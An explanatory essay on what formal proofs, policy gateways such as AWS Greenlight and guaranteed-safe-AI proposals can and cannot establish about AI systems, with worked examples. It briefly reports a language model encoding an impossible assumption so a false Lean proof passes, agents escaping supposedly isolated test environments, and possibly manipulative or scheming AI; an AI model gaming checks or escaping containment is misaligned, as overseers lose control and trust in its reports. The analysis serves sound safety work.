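In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, software engineer Alperen Keles (2026) argues that people can check a bug report but often can't check a claim of formal verification. A bug report names an input and a failure, so anyone can run the program to see whether it fails. Software checks the steps of a formal proof, but a person still has to judge the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover, which are all hard to review. A proof also makes a claim about every case, so a single mistake can invalidate it.

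In the past, Keles continues, readers could rely on reputation and review. The researchers behind CompCert and seL4 would have embarrassed themselves by proving something trivial, other experts examined the work, and people built further systems on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than those experts can review. He wants people to stop using the phrase and to state which properties of which system they have proved, and what the proof assumes.

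*The proof is in the spec* (Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus, 2026) describes a language model that was asked to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct value is $9 \times 5 = 45$. The model declared $x$ to be a non-negative whole number. No such number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false answer. The proof itself would contain no error, so a reader would have to notice what kind of number $x$ is to find the problem.

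Proof checkers can themselves have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Such bugs matter more when AI systems generate millions of proof attempts, because one attempt may happen to exploit a bug.

Tolmach and Klaus also make much of the best case against Keles, although they wrote six weeks before him. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the answer. They agree that a checker can't tell whether a formal model matches the program or whether the specification matches what people want. But they regard these as engineering problems with known remedies:

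- A program can translate the code into the formal language by fixed rules, which people can prove correct or at least test, instead of leaving the translation to a language model.
- Developers can run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. This doesn't prove that they match, but it cheaply exposes many differences.
- Experts can review the specification before anyone starts on the proof, as they did for seL4.

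*Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how Category Labs, a blockchain developer, closed such a gap. The company first proved that a set of account checks worked in a mathematical model and found a design mistake before anyone had written the program. It later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model.

Keles's comparison with testing is also uneven. A bug report is easy to check because it only claims that a bug exists. The testing result that corresponds to a proof is "we tested this and found nothing", and an outsider can't easily check that either. The outsider would need to know which inputs the testers chose, what they counted as a failure, and whether a bug like the one in the image decoder lay just beyond the limits of their tests. A failed proof often leads to an ordinary bug report, as it did in Anthropic's project.

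The parts of a proof that need review can also be much smaller than the software, and they can be reusable. Fixing a mistake in DeepMind's description of the Arm processor fixes it for every later proof that uses the description. People can also test such a description against real chips. So the argument doesn't show that testing gives stronger assurance than proof. Keles is right about the wording, though. Users couldn't tell from the word "verified" alone whether the proofs covered lean-zip's archive reader or ChaCha20's faster versions, but they could have told from a list of what each proof covers.

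How much review a specification needs is still an open question. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Amazon engineer Niko Matsakis (2026) expects programmers to describe what they want in general terms and let an agent write the formulas. He would trust the agent with a tedious but simple rule about counting servers. Chaudhuri's team had experts review every specification, which makes sense for an encryption protocol that protects private messages. Matsakis also points out that people won't pay for a proof that costs more than the mistake it prevents. By the same test, the shop should have a person review its rule limiting payments to 200 euros, because the rule is short enough for the owner to read and a mistake in it would be expensive.

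### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight brings these claims to agents like the shop's. AWS released it as a preview at its re:Invent conference in December 2026, and Delta Air Lines is among the companies that plan to use it. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the process:

1. The customer selects material such as written procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from it.
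2. Automated reasoning, which is software that draws logical conclusions from rules, looks for conflicts and for ways to reach resources that the agent shouldn't use.
3. The customer sees which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, then approves or rejects it.
4. A gateway or a sandbox outside the agent's harness checks every tool call against the approved rules and blocks violations. It refuses access to tools and network addresses unless the customer has allowed them.

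The gateway's policy layer uses Cedar, a language for permissions that AWS designed so that people can read the rules and programs can analyse them. The shop's limit could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 200 };
```

Suppose an employee adds a second rule that permits any refund to business customers. In Cedar, one matching permission is enough, so the 200-euro limit no longer applies to them. A solver can check whether the rules ever permit more than 200 euros and return a counterexample, such as a refund of 201 euros to a business customer. The shop can then restore the limit by adding a rule that forbids refunds above 200 euros, because in Cedar a prohibition overrides every permission. If the solver finds that no possible request breaks the limit, it has proved the limit for this set of rules.

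AWS's Greenlight searches combinations of an AI agent's possible tool calls for one that breaks a rule, according to *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. If there is none, AWS's Bice calls the result a mathematical proof that the agent stays within its limits. He adds that the proof applies only to the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. Customers have to choose the right rules themselves, and Bice describes Greenlight as one tool among several.

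AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, promised more in his keynote. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* quotes him as saying that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". A solver doesn't misinterpret a formal rule, but a language model drafts that rule from ordinary prose and can easily misread the prose, as the translation experiments with planning problems showed. The main protection is the customer's approval, which works only if the customer reads the formal rule carefully.

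Garman also calculated that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step completes 1,000 steps without error only about 35 percent of the time (the correct figure is about 37 percent). Greenlight can block errors that break a rule, but a blocked step can still leave the task unfinished, as with the shop's 100 complaints.

Bice suggests that an airline could tell its agent never to leave a passenger stranded, and he calls this a rule, not an instruction. A gateway that only blocks tool calls can't enforce it, because an agent can strand a passenger by doing nothing, and such a gateway, like the monitors that Schneider studied, can't make the agent act. The airline could enforce a narrower rule, such as "never cancel a booking before confirming its replacement".

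Like the proof of the shop's limit, a proof about Greenlight's rules limits what the agent can do only if the agent has no way to act outside those rules. In 2026, agents at more than one AI company left their test environments. The developers had thought these environments were isolated, but nobody had proved it.

AWS makes a different kind of claim for an earlier product, Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a model's written answers with a policy to catch false statements. Vibe Index's *Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning* repeats the usual figure of "up to 99% verification accuracy". The figure presumably reflects how accurately software translates an English answer into logical statements, since the logical deduction that follows doesn't need an accuracy rating. AWS states in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that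 the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

At 99 percent accuracy, the product would misjudge 1,000 of 100,000 answers. Bice used the same arithmetic for an airline agent that makes 100,000 booking changes a day, and he considered 1,000 stranded passengers unacceptable. A misjudged answer is less serious because it may do no harm, but a check with that error rate doesn't prove that the answers are right.

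Greenlight largely avoids this problem because a tool call already has separate fields, such as an amount and an order number. The difficult translation happens when the customer writes the rules, and people can review it before the agent starts work. This approach suits the shop's 200-euro payment limit, but not a limit on what the agent promises in its emails.

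## The dispute over proofs about effects in the world

The shop can prove that its harness never sends a payment above 200 euros, but it can't prove that no customer will get an electric shock from a kettle the agent told them to keep using, because that depends on the kettle, the wiring and the customer. Some researchers nevertheless want proofs that a powerful AI system's effects on people and things will stay within safe limits, whatever the system does. Critics think such proofs are unattainable, and computer scientists were having much the same argument in 1979.

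### Two proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the more ambitious proposal in *Provably Safe Systems*. They expect AI systems that can outwit any human guard. They want to constrain such systems with mathematics, because even a superintelligent machine "can't do what's provably impossible". Chips would run only software that carries a proof that it meets a specification. Dangerous devices would contain secure hardware that checks a formal rule before every action. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, ordered its DNA from a laboratory and tried to spread it with drones, the design program, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety to work.

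Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of steps must violate it, and a clever enough adversary may find that sequence. This argument is correct for a finite system that the axioms describe completely. But the proof may be far too long to find, and the axioms may leave out the attack. For example, a description of a chip in ones and zeros doesn't include someone heating it until it makes mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect every possible physical attack, and they list proving that such sensors work as an unsolved problem.

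The next year, both joined a group of 17 researchers who proposed a more flexible framework. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combine three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

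The shop's proof about its harness needs no world model, because it relates the language model's proposal to the payment order, and both are data. Proving a specification about outcomes, such as electric shocks, requires a model of the world.

In the formal definition, a policy $\pi$ is the system's way of choosing actions. For each state and action, the world model $m$ gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It gives a set because the modellers may not know the exact probabilities. The specification $\psi$ assigns every policy a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier $V_\psi$ calculates a range for that value. The system qualifies if the range falls within limits that people have agreed on, for example

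$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq [0.999,\; 1]$$

Suppose a drone leaves its permitted area only if a strong gust hits it, and the modellers know only that such a gust occurs on between one in 2,000 and one in 1,000 flights. The probability that the drone stays inside is then between 0.999 and 0.9995, so it qualifies.

The two proposals therefore differ in the guarantees they seek. Tegmark and Omohundro want certainty, and probability appears only in their list of open problems. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or even an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computer runs longer. Such an estimate is little help to someone who has to decide today, and it scores only 6 or 7 on their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers unless its error after a finite time has a known limit. They ask for at least 8. The tree search in *BEAVER* would probably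 score 9, but it has no world model, because its specification is about text.

Another condition in the definition, which is harder to meet, is that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and overestimate the danger where it can't be exact.

### The debate of 1979 to 1988

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that proofs about programs don't get the scrutiny that makes people trust mathematical proofs. Mathematicians publish many faulty proofs, and they find the mistakes by explaining proofs to each other, simplifying them and using the results elsewhere. Nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because it is long and dull. Proof checkers such as Lean have largely resolved this objection for the steps of a proof, since they check them mechanically. The objection still applies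 to specifications, and Keles's complaint about AI-written proofs is a modern version of it.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) raised the problem that now divides supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI. He pointed out that a proof of correctness compares two descriptions, the program and the specification, and can't show that either one fits the world. In October 1960, for example, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack because its radar had detected the rising moon. A program can meet its specification and still make this mistake if whoever wrote the specification didn't think of the moon.

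Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, applied the point to the computer itself. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show that the machine behaves as its manual describes. The article drew furious letters, including one from a group of well-known computer scientists who complained that Fetzer had misrepresented the purpose of verification. Fetzer was right about the logic, but the practical importance of his point depends on how often a physical system departs from its description, which is rare for processors and common for living things.

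### Dickson's critique

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) revives these objections and adds evidence from engineering and biology. Its basic claim, which comes from Smith, is that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is a guarantee about a simplified description of it. No self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, despite huge investment and the lives at stake.

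Dickson's best example is a Mars landing. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify software for the Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021. The guarantee covered faults in the program's design, but not a broken transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

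Even the 20 percent may be optimistic. In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines. The software requirements didn't mention the jolt, so a proof that the program met them might not have prevented the crash.

Dickson then argues that the most worrying dangers are too complex to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. For a chatbot that might mislead people, the modeller wouldn't know whose mind to simulate, because anyone might read the answer.

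A simulation also needs data about its starting point. In 2024, researchers at Google published a 1.4-petabyte map of about one millionth of a human brain. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up more than a billion terabytes, and making it would require scanning the whole brain.

Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. Attestation can help with the software, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework's authors, proposes combining it with tamper-resistant hardware. This is a reasonable answer for chips, but it doesn't work for a drone's rotor, which can wear out after the inspection.

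### A geofenced drone

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that uses GPS to restrict its operation to a permitted area. A drone with such a limit (a geofence) is simple enough to show exactly where a proof depends on the physical world.

Suppose an AI pilot may fly the drone however it likes, except that a small conventional program watches the distance to the fence. When the measured distance falls to $D$, the program takes over and brakes. The specification is that the drone stops before the fence. The world model has these assumptions:

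- The GPS position is wrong by at most $e$.
- The drone flies at speed $v$ or less until the brakes take effect, which takes at most a time $t$.
- The brakes slow the drone at a rate of at least $a$ in still air, and wind reduces this by at most $w$.

When the program reacts, the drone may already be $e$ closer to the fence than the GPS reading suggests. It then travels up to $vt$ before the brakes take effect, and up to $v^2/2(a-w)$ while braking. It therefore stops in time if

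$$D \;\ge\; e + vt + \frac{v^2}{2(a-w)}$$

If the GPS error is 5 metres, the speed is 15 metres per second, the delay is half a second, and $a = 5$ and $w = 2$ metres per second squared, the distance is 5 + 7.5 + 37.5 = 50 metres. The proof holds for any pilot, just as the proof about the shop's harness holds for any language model.

| Assumption | Share of the 50 metres | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
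| GPS error of at most 5 metres | 5 | Signals bounce off buildings, or an attacker broadcasts false ones |
| Speed and reaction time within their limits | 7.5 | The program freezes, or a tailwind pushes the drone above its top speed |
| Brakes strong enough despite the wind | 37.5 | A stronger gust, a heavier load or a damaged rotor |

If a gust raises $w$ from 2 to 3, the required distance grows to almost 69 metres, and a drone that starts braking 50 metres from the fence may overshoot it by nearly 19 metres. At $w = 5$, the brakes can't stop the drone. An attacker who shifts the GPS reading by 200 metres can lead the drone across the fence even without wind. The theorem remains true in each case because it applies only when its assumptions hold.

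A probabilistic version accounts for the chance that these assumptions fail. If the wind and the GPS error each exceed their limits on at most one flight in 10,000, and everything else works, the drone crosses the fence on at most two flights in 10,000. These rates must be measured. By the rule for tests without failures, 30,000 flights in which the wind stayed within its limit would support a rate of at most one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, if future flights take place in similar weather. The GPS rate covers errors caused by reflections from buildings, but not an attacker, who can send false signals on every flight. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors, and list reliable sensor data as another open problem.

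Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for errors in the world model as a whole. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A 20-minute flight with ten decisions per second has 12,000 steps. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is 98.8 percent. Reaching 99.99 percent would require an error rate of about one step in 120 million.

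The drone can also measure the wind and land before the wind reaches the limit. This monitoring is part of relying on the drone's guarantee, which assumes moderate wind. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is true only of an unconditional guarantee.

The fence is also an easy specification. A drone that stays inside can still fall on someone.

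### Whether the critique attacks the right claim

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that Dickson sets up a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a proved upper limit on the probability of failure lies between the two. This is an accurate description of the 2024 framework, but Dickson's criticism still applies to the 2023 proposal, which does promise certainty. Dickson is also right that proponents have suggested ambitious applications. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a household robot that ensures no harm comes to humans, and an AI system whose geoengineering plans verifiably stabilise the climate.

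Dickson also doubts that a probabilistic guarantee would be worth much for the most serious dangers, since even a 1 percent chance that a DNA synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen is alarming. Whether this objection works depends on where the 1 percent comes from. If it's the share of harmful orders that slip past a filter, an attacker can keep ordering until one does. If the proof accounts for the attacker's best strategy and the remaining risk comes from random hardware faults, the attacker can't deliberately trigger the failures. The guarantee can then be useful if the risk is low enough, though 1 percent would still be too high.

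### Bounding without simulating

The supporters' best answer to the argument from complexity is that safety rarely requires an exact prediction. A model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees is imprecise, but if it's right, it's enough to prove that the temperature never reaches 60. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. The drone's proof uses one, because it covers every wind up to the limit without predicting the actual wind.

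*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the idea to viruses. A program would model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus into the cell, instead of simulating a body. If no pair could, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This shows that Dickson is wrong to think that safety requires simulating the whole body. But the test still needs an error limit for every predicted protein interaction, and the reply gives none. Even a perfect test for infection would miss DNA that codes for a poison, or a virus that kills crops. The reply's example from robotics is a table-tennis robot whose designers modelled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but the reply concedes that this model has no certified error limit either.

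A much narrower rule is feasible today. A synthesiser could refuse any order that matches a list of known pathogens, and a proof could show that its software always checks the list. Dalrymple and colleagues include machines that can't make certain pathogens among their near-term goals. Like the shop's 200-euro limit, such a rule needs no model of the human body, but it wouldn't block orders for a new pathogen.

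Harm to others is hard to specify even when no biology is involved. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* imagines a program whose harmless-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. A proof that the program never does this would have to cover every other system on the internet. In the same discussion, Omohundro proposes protecting the possible targets by replacing vulnerable infrastructure with systems designed to be verifiable. This is convincing for servers, because no program can trigger such a bug in a server proven not to have one, but it doesn't extend to biological harm, because nobody can redesign the human body to be verifiable.

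Omohundro adds that physicists already know the basic laws behind everything in daily life. Other commenters disagree about how far this helps. They point to freezing water, where scientists still rely on measurements to choose approximations that work. Engineers can verify a design against such approximations, but they need experiments to find out how well an approximation fits.

### Starting data and human behaviour

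Dalrymple and colleagues concede that perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of the cells it meets. They would estimate that state from observations and allow for the uncertainty. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that complete data are unnecessary when the aim is only to keep a quantity below a limit.

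This answers the objection for systems in which errors stay small. The drone measures its position repeatedly, so an error in one reading doesn't build up. In a chaotic system, however, errors multiply. An uncertainty of one centimetre that doubles every second exceeds ten metres after ten seconds, and a limit that allows for it soon becomes useless. As conceded in the reply, the approach suits well-understood systems without much chaos, such as power grids and supply chains.

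Dickson also expects any guarantees to hold only for short periods. That is enough for the drone, because the supervising program only has to confirm that it can still stop the drone, and it checks again a moment later. The same design works wherever there is a safe fallback, but a doctor who has given the wrong drug has none to return to.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for every behaviour in some broad class instead of predicting what a person will do. This works for a pedestrian, who can't run faster than a known speed. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could do the same for human psychology, given that the framework is meant for AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. The post's partial answer is to have a verifier prove that a solution is the only correct one. The AI system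 can then only give that answer or stay silent, which leaves hardly any room for a hidden message. But few tasks have exactly one correct answer, and the post says the approach is unsuitable for chatbots.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the simplest objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which is that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds therefore says of the problem that the framework has "just moved it around a bit", and would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

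Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down. In the drone example, designers can see from the formula which measurements matter most, since braking in the wind accounts for three quarters of the distance. But writing assumptions down only helps when the list is short enough for people to examine. People could not examine the assumptions in a learned simulator with billions of parameters, and Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly rate such simulators near the bottom of their scale.

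They also argue that if AI systems can become dangerous by reliably carrying out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't follow, because an AI system could be dangerous with a model that is much too crude to prove anyone safe. A burglar needs to find only one open window and can try another if the first is locked, whereas a proof that the house is secure has to cover every window, door and key.

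### Cheaper models and the Safeguarded AI programme

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects less help with models and specifications, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that AI assistants will draft formal models, look for contradictions and generate surprising examples for experts to judge. People would still review the result, because a mistaken or scheming assistant could otherwise corrupt the model.

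The events of 2026 support both sides. Omohundro's 2024 comment cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the AI-written proofs about Signal's code fit that forecast. But specifications still took most of the researchers' effort, and the physical object in their model was a processor whose designers had documented its behaviour, whereas no such documentation exists for a human cell. AI can reduce the work of writing a model and drawing conclusions from it, but someone still has to run experiments to check whether the model is right.

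The main public attempt to build the framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its original plan covered languages for writing world models and specifications, AI systems that use them, and trials in practical fields such as energy. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* described most of the wider agenda as at an early stage or not really working, but thought its plans for securing software were worth saving. The AI-written proofs of 2026 support making that exception, since they are about software.

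A power grid would be a fairer test than a virus or a chatbot of whether proofs can cover effects in the world. Grid operators have good physical models and long records of faults, so they could compare a proved limit on blackouts with the number that occur.

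## How to state and justify a claim of verifiability

Every kind of evidence described so far supports a narrower claim than an advertiser would like to print. The shop can find that narrower claim by starting from its evidence, filling in the seven parts of a complete claim (object, property, range of cases, assumptions, strength, evidence, and who can check it), and writing down only what they contain. It can then ask someone else to look for a case in which all the evidence is correct but the claim, as a customer would read it, is false.

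"Provably safe" fails this test. The proof about the harness can be correct even if the agent pays one customer 199 euros five times, or tells another to keep using a kettle that gives electric shocks. The narrower claim "Our software never sends a payment above 200 euros" remains true in both cases.

### Five claims rewritten

Suppose the shop has a machine-checked proof about the harness, its test on 3,000 emails, a zero-knowledge proof for each reply, a checker that looks for replies that break its policy, and a payment log.

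| As advertised | What the evidence supports | Corrected wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Our refund agent is provably safe" | The harness sends no payment above 200 euros and none without a valid order number, if the compiler, database and payment service work and no other route to the money exists | "Our software never sends a payment above 200 euros or one without a valid order number, whatever the AI proposes. We publish the proof and its assumptions. It doesn't cover the number of refunds or the advice in our emails." |
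| "Cryptographically verified answers" | The named weights and settings produced this reply from this message | "Each reply comes with a cryptographic proof that the model we name produced it from your message. The proof doesn't show that the reply is right." |
| "Formally verified agent" | A proof about the harness and a test of the model | "We have formally verified our agent's payment limit, but not its language model. In 3,000 randomly chosen emails from last spring, the model never proposed more than 200 euros. For similar mail, this puts the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence." |
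| "99% accurate checks" | The checker caught 35 of 50 bad replies and wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 good ones | "In our test, the checker caught 35 of 50 replies that broke our policy and wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 that didn't." |
| "Fully auditable" | The harness writes a log entry before every payment, and an outside accountant can read the log | "Our software records the order number, the amount and the result of each check before it pays. Our outside accountant can read these records, and you can ask for those about your own orders." |

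The 99 percent figure is calculated correctly but misleading. If 1 percent of replies break the policy, the checker judges 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.70, or 98.7 percent, of all replies correctly. A checker that never flagged anything would do slightly better, at 99 percent. When failures are rare, accuracy depends very little on how many of them a checker catches, so the shop should publish the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

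The corrected claim about auditing still has a gap, because if the shop can edit its own log, the accountant can't tell whether somebody has removed an entry. The shop could send the accountant a hash of the log every evening, so that any later change to that day's entries would show. Even so, the claim would only be that people can inspect the payments, not that anyone does.

### Labels for the state of a proof

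The first corrected claim relies on the words "machine-checked proof", which researchers use for work at very different stages of completion. To avoid confusion, Koomullil gives each formal statement in the paper on certificates one of four labels:

- *Compiled* means that Lean has checked the proof and an audit has found no undeclared assumptions. The shop could use this label for the 200-euro limit once Lean accepts the proof.
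- *Specified* means that the statement is exact but has no machine-checked proof yet. The cap on the total for each order would be at this stage if an engineer had written out the argument on paper.
- *Architecturally enforced* means that the type of the data rules out a violation. If the field for the amount can hold only whole numbers from 1 to 200, a program that tries to store 5,000 in it won't compile or will stop with an error.
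- *Conjectural* means that there is only an informal argument, such as the shop's belief that fraudsters can't reach the payment service by another route.

The audit is necessary because Lean has a placeholder called `sorry`, which programmers write where a proof is still missing. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) shows that a certificate made entirely of such placeholders passes the type check although it proves nothing. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and the placeholder appears in that list. The audit accepts Lean's three standard axioms and any others the author has declared.

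The labels show readers how much of a paper's headline result is finished. The patent paper's title describes its analysis as formally verified. Its table of results shows that Lean has checked one core calculation, which measures how far a product matches a patent claim once a learned model has scored the individual elements. Most of the theorems about the other analyses are informal sketches. In the later paper on certificates, one theorem limits how far a small change in the input can spread through a chain of processing stages. The two-stage version is compiled, but the version for any number of stages is only specified. A company with a five-stage system could easily cite the theorem without noticing that the version it needs has not been compiled.

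Koomullil writes that the later paper took over the labels unchanged, but the two lists differ. The patent paper has no "conjectural" label but does have "architecturally mitigated", for an unverified program whose every output Lean checks. Anyone who uses such labels should therefore print the definitions next to them. "Architecturally mitigated" would be a useful label for proofs written by language models. The shop would also need its own label for test results, perhaps "measured", with the sample and the date, because none of Koomullil's labels fits the test on 3,000 emails.

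A compiled theorem may still depend on declared assumptions, which Koomullil ranks by how much an auditor can trust them. Lean's own axioms are the most trusted, followed by standard mathematical facts that nobody has yet put into Lean in the required form, then assumptions about cryptography, and finally judgements by people or learned models. Describing the hash function in Lean wouldn't remove the assumption that nobody can find two files with the same hash, although Koomullil expects it to remove the cryptographic assumptions. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, and no one has proved that they are hard to find.

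Koomullil treats learned judgements more practically, with a table that lists, for each of the five in the software, its assumptions, the test results that should support it, the inputs those tests cover and when to repeat them. For example, the owner of a system that uses a model to detect contradictions should retest the model every month and whenever the model or the document collection changes. The shop could do the same for the checker that reads its replies.

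### Guarantees don't form a ladder

A system can have a stronger guarantee but lack a weaker one. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) describes such a system. A committee of ten agents judges whether some evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Each agent submits a verdict with its reasoning, and an attacker may control up to two agents. If at least five agents sign the result, the protocol issues a certificate, which can also contain a numerical summary of the signers' reasoning.

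The protocol has four possible guarantees. The last column shows whether each held in a round the researchers recorded during their own tests.

| Guarantee | What it means | What it depends on | Recorded round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | All honest participants record the same result | Every machine computes exactly the same numbers | Held |
| Valid certificate | Five different agents signed, so at least three honest ones did | Nobody can forge a signature, and honest agents sign only one result | Held |
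| Similar reasoning | The summary is close to the reasoning of every honest signer | The signers' texts lie within a fixed distance of one of them | Held |
| Correct verdict | The verdict is the one that most honest agents chose | Nothing in the original protocol ensured this | Failed |

In that round, five honest agents answered "insufficient" and three answered "support". The two corrupted agents also voted "support", which tied the vote, and the protocol broke ties in favour of "support". The five agents who voted "support" had given similar enough reasons for the protocol to issue its strongest type of certificate for that answer. The honest majority's answer, "insufficient", matched the benchmark's reference answer.

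The reverse implication between the guarantees doesn't hold either. Some certificates record only a verdict, which may well be correct. They contain no summary of the reasoning, so they can't guarantee that the reasoning is similar.

The protocol failed because it checked the size of the winning group and the similarity of its reasoning, but not its lead over the other groups. Xu and Ounis added four lines that require a lead of at least one vote, which prevents the recorded failure. With this change, the committee settled slightly fewer of the 50 test questions (88 percent, down from 90) when the corrupted agents couldn't read the others' answers first, and the same share (92 percent) when they could.

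A lead of one vote still doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Suppose four honest agents answer "insufficient", three "support" and one "refute", and the two corrupted agents vote "support". "Support" wins by five to four, although "insufficient" got more honest votes. A lead of three is enough, because removing two corrupted votes still leaves the winner ahead by at least one. With that rule, the committee settles only 72 percent of the questions in the first setting and 64 percent in the second. An earlier version of the paper stated this rule but proved only that smaller leads can fail, which is a good reason to distinguish "specified" from "compiled".

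Even the guarantees that held are weaker than they look. Agreement requires every machine to produce identical numbers, because the certificate contains a hash of them. When the researchers repeated the calculation in a second software environment, the numbers differed by about 0.0000004, which is harmless for most purposes but can change a hash completely. The theorem about similar reasoning requires all the signers' texts to be close to one central text, but the program only checked that they formed a chain of close neighbours. In 5 of 73 certified rounds, the texts didn't meet the theorem's condition, although the summary happened to stay within the promised distance. The program also simulated the signatures, so the tests don't show whether a real signature scheme would be secure.

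If the shop used such a committee to decide whether complaints are genuine, a customer might receive a valid certificate for a wrong decision to refuse a refund. The shop would have to say which of the four guarantees it was offering.

### How guarantees combine

A customer cares about the whole system, but the evidence usually comes in pieces. Engineers combine the pieces with assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component has an assumption $A$ about what it receives and a guarantee $G$ about what it does in return. If the first component's guarantee implies the second component's assumption, the two form a chain:

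$$A_1 \Rightarrow G_1, \quad G_1 \Rightarrow A_2, \quad A_2 \Rightarrow G_2 \quad \text{together give} \quad A_1 \Rightarrow (G_1 \text{ and } G_2)$$

In the refund agent, the harness guarantees that the amount in a payment order is at most 200. The payment service guarantees that it pays exactly the amount ordered, assuming that the amount is in euros. Nothing guarantees that assumption, but the gap can go unnoticed until the shop starts selling to Britain and the harness sends the number 200 for an order in pounds. Both components still do what their documentation promises, but the amount is no longer in euros. The shop has to prove or enforce the middle step, $G_1 \Rightarrow A_2$, as carefully as the other two.

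Many guarantees hold only with some probability. If the system fails whenever any of its parts fails, the union bound gives an upper limit on the chance of failure:

$$\Pr(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } F_k) \;\le\; \Pr(F_1) + \Pr(F_2) + \dots + \Pr(F_k)$$

The bound holds whether or not the failures are related. With failure rates of 1 and 2 percent, the chance that at least one part fails is 3 percent if the failures never coincide and 2 percent if the first part fails only when the second does.

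Now suppose the shop has a cryptographic proof that a program applied its refund rule correctly, with a one-in-a-million chance that the proof is a forgery. A reviewer who has read the rule thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it fails to express what the shop wants. The chance that one of these things is wrong is at most

$$0.000001 + 0.05 = 0.050001$$

or about 5 percent. If the shop paid for a proof system that was a thousand times harder to cheat, the total would still be about 5 percent. A second review that halved the doubt about the rule would bring it down to about 2.5 percent. An advertisement that mentioned only the one in a million would describe the least important part of the risk.

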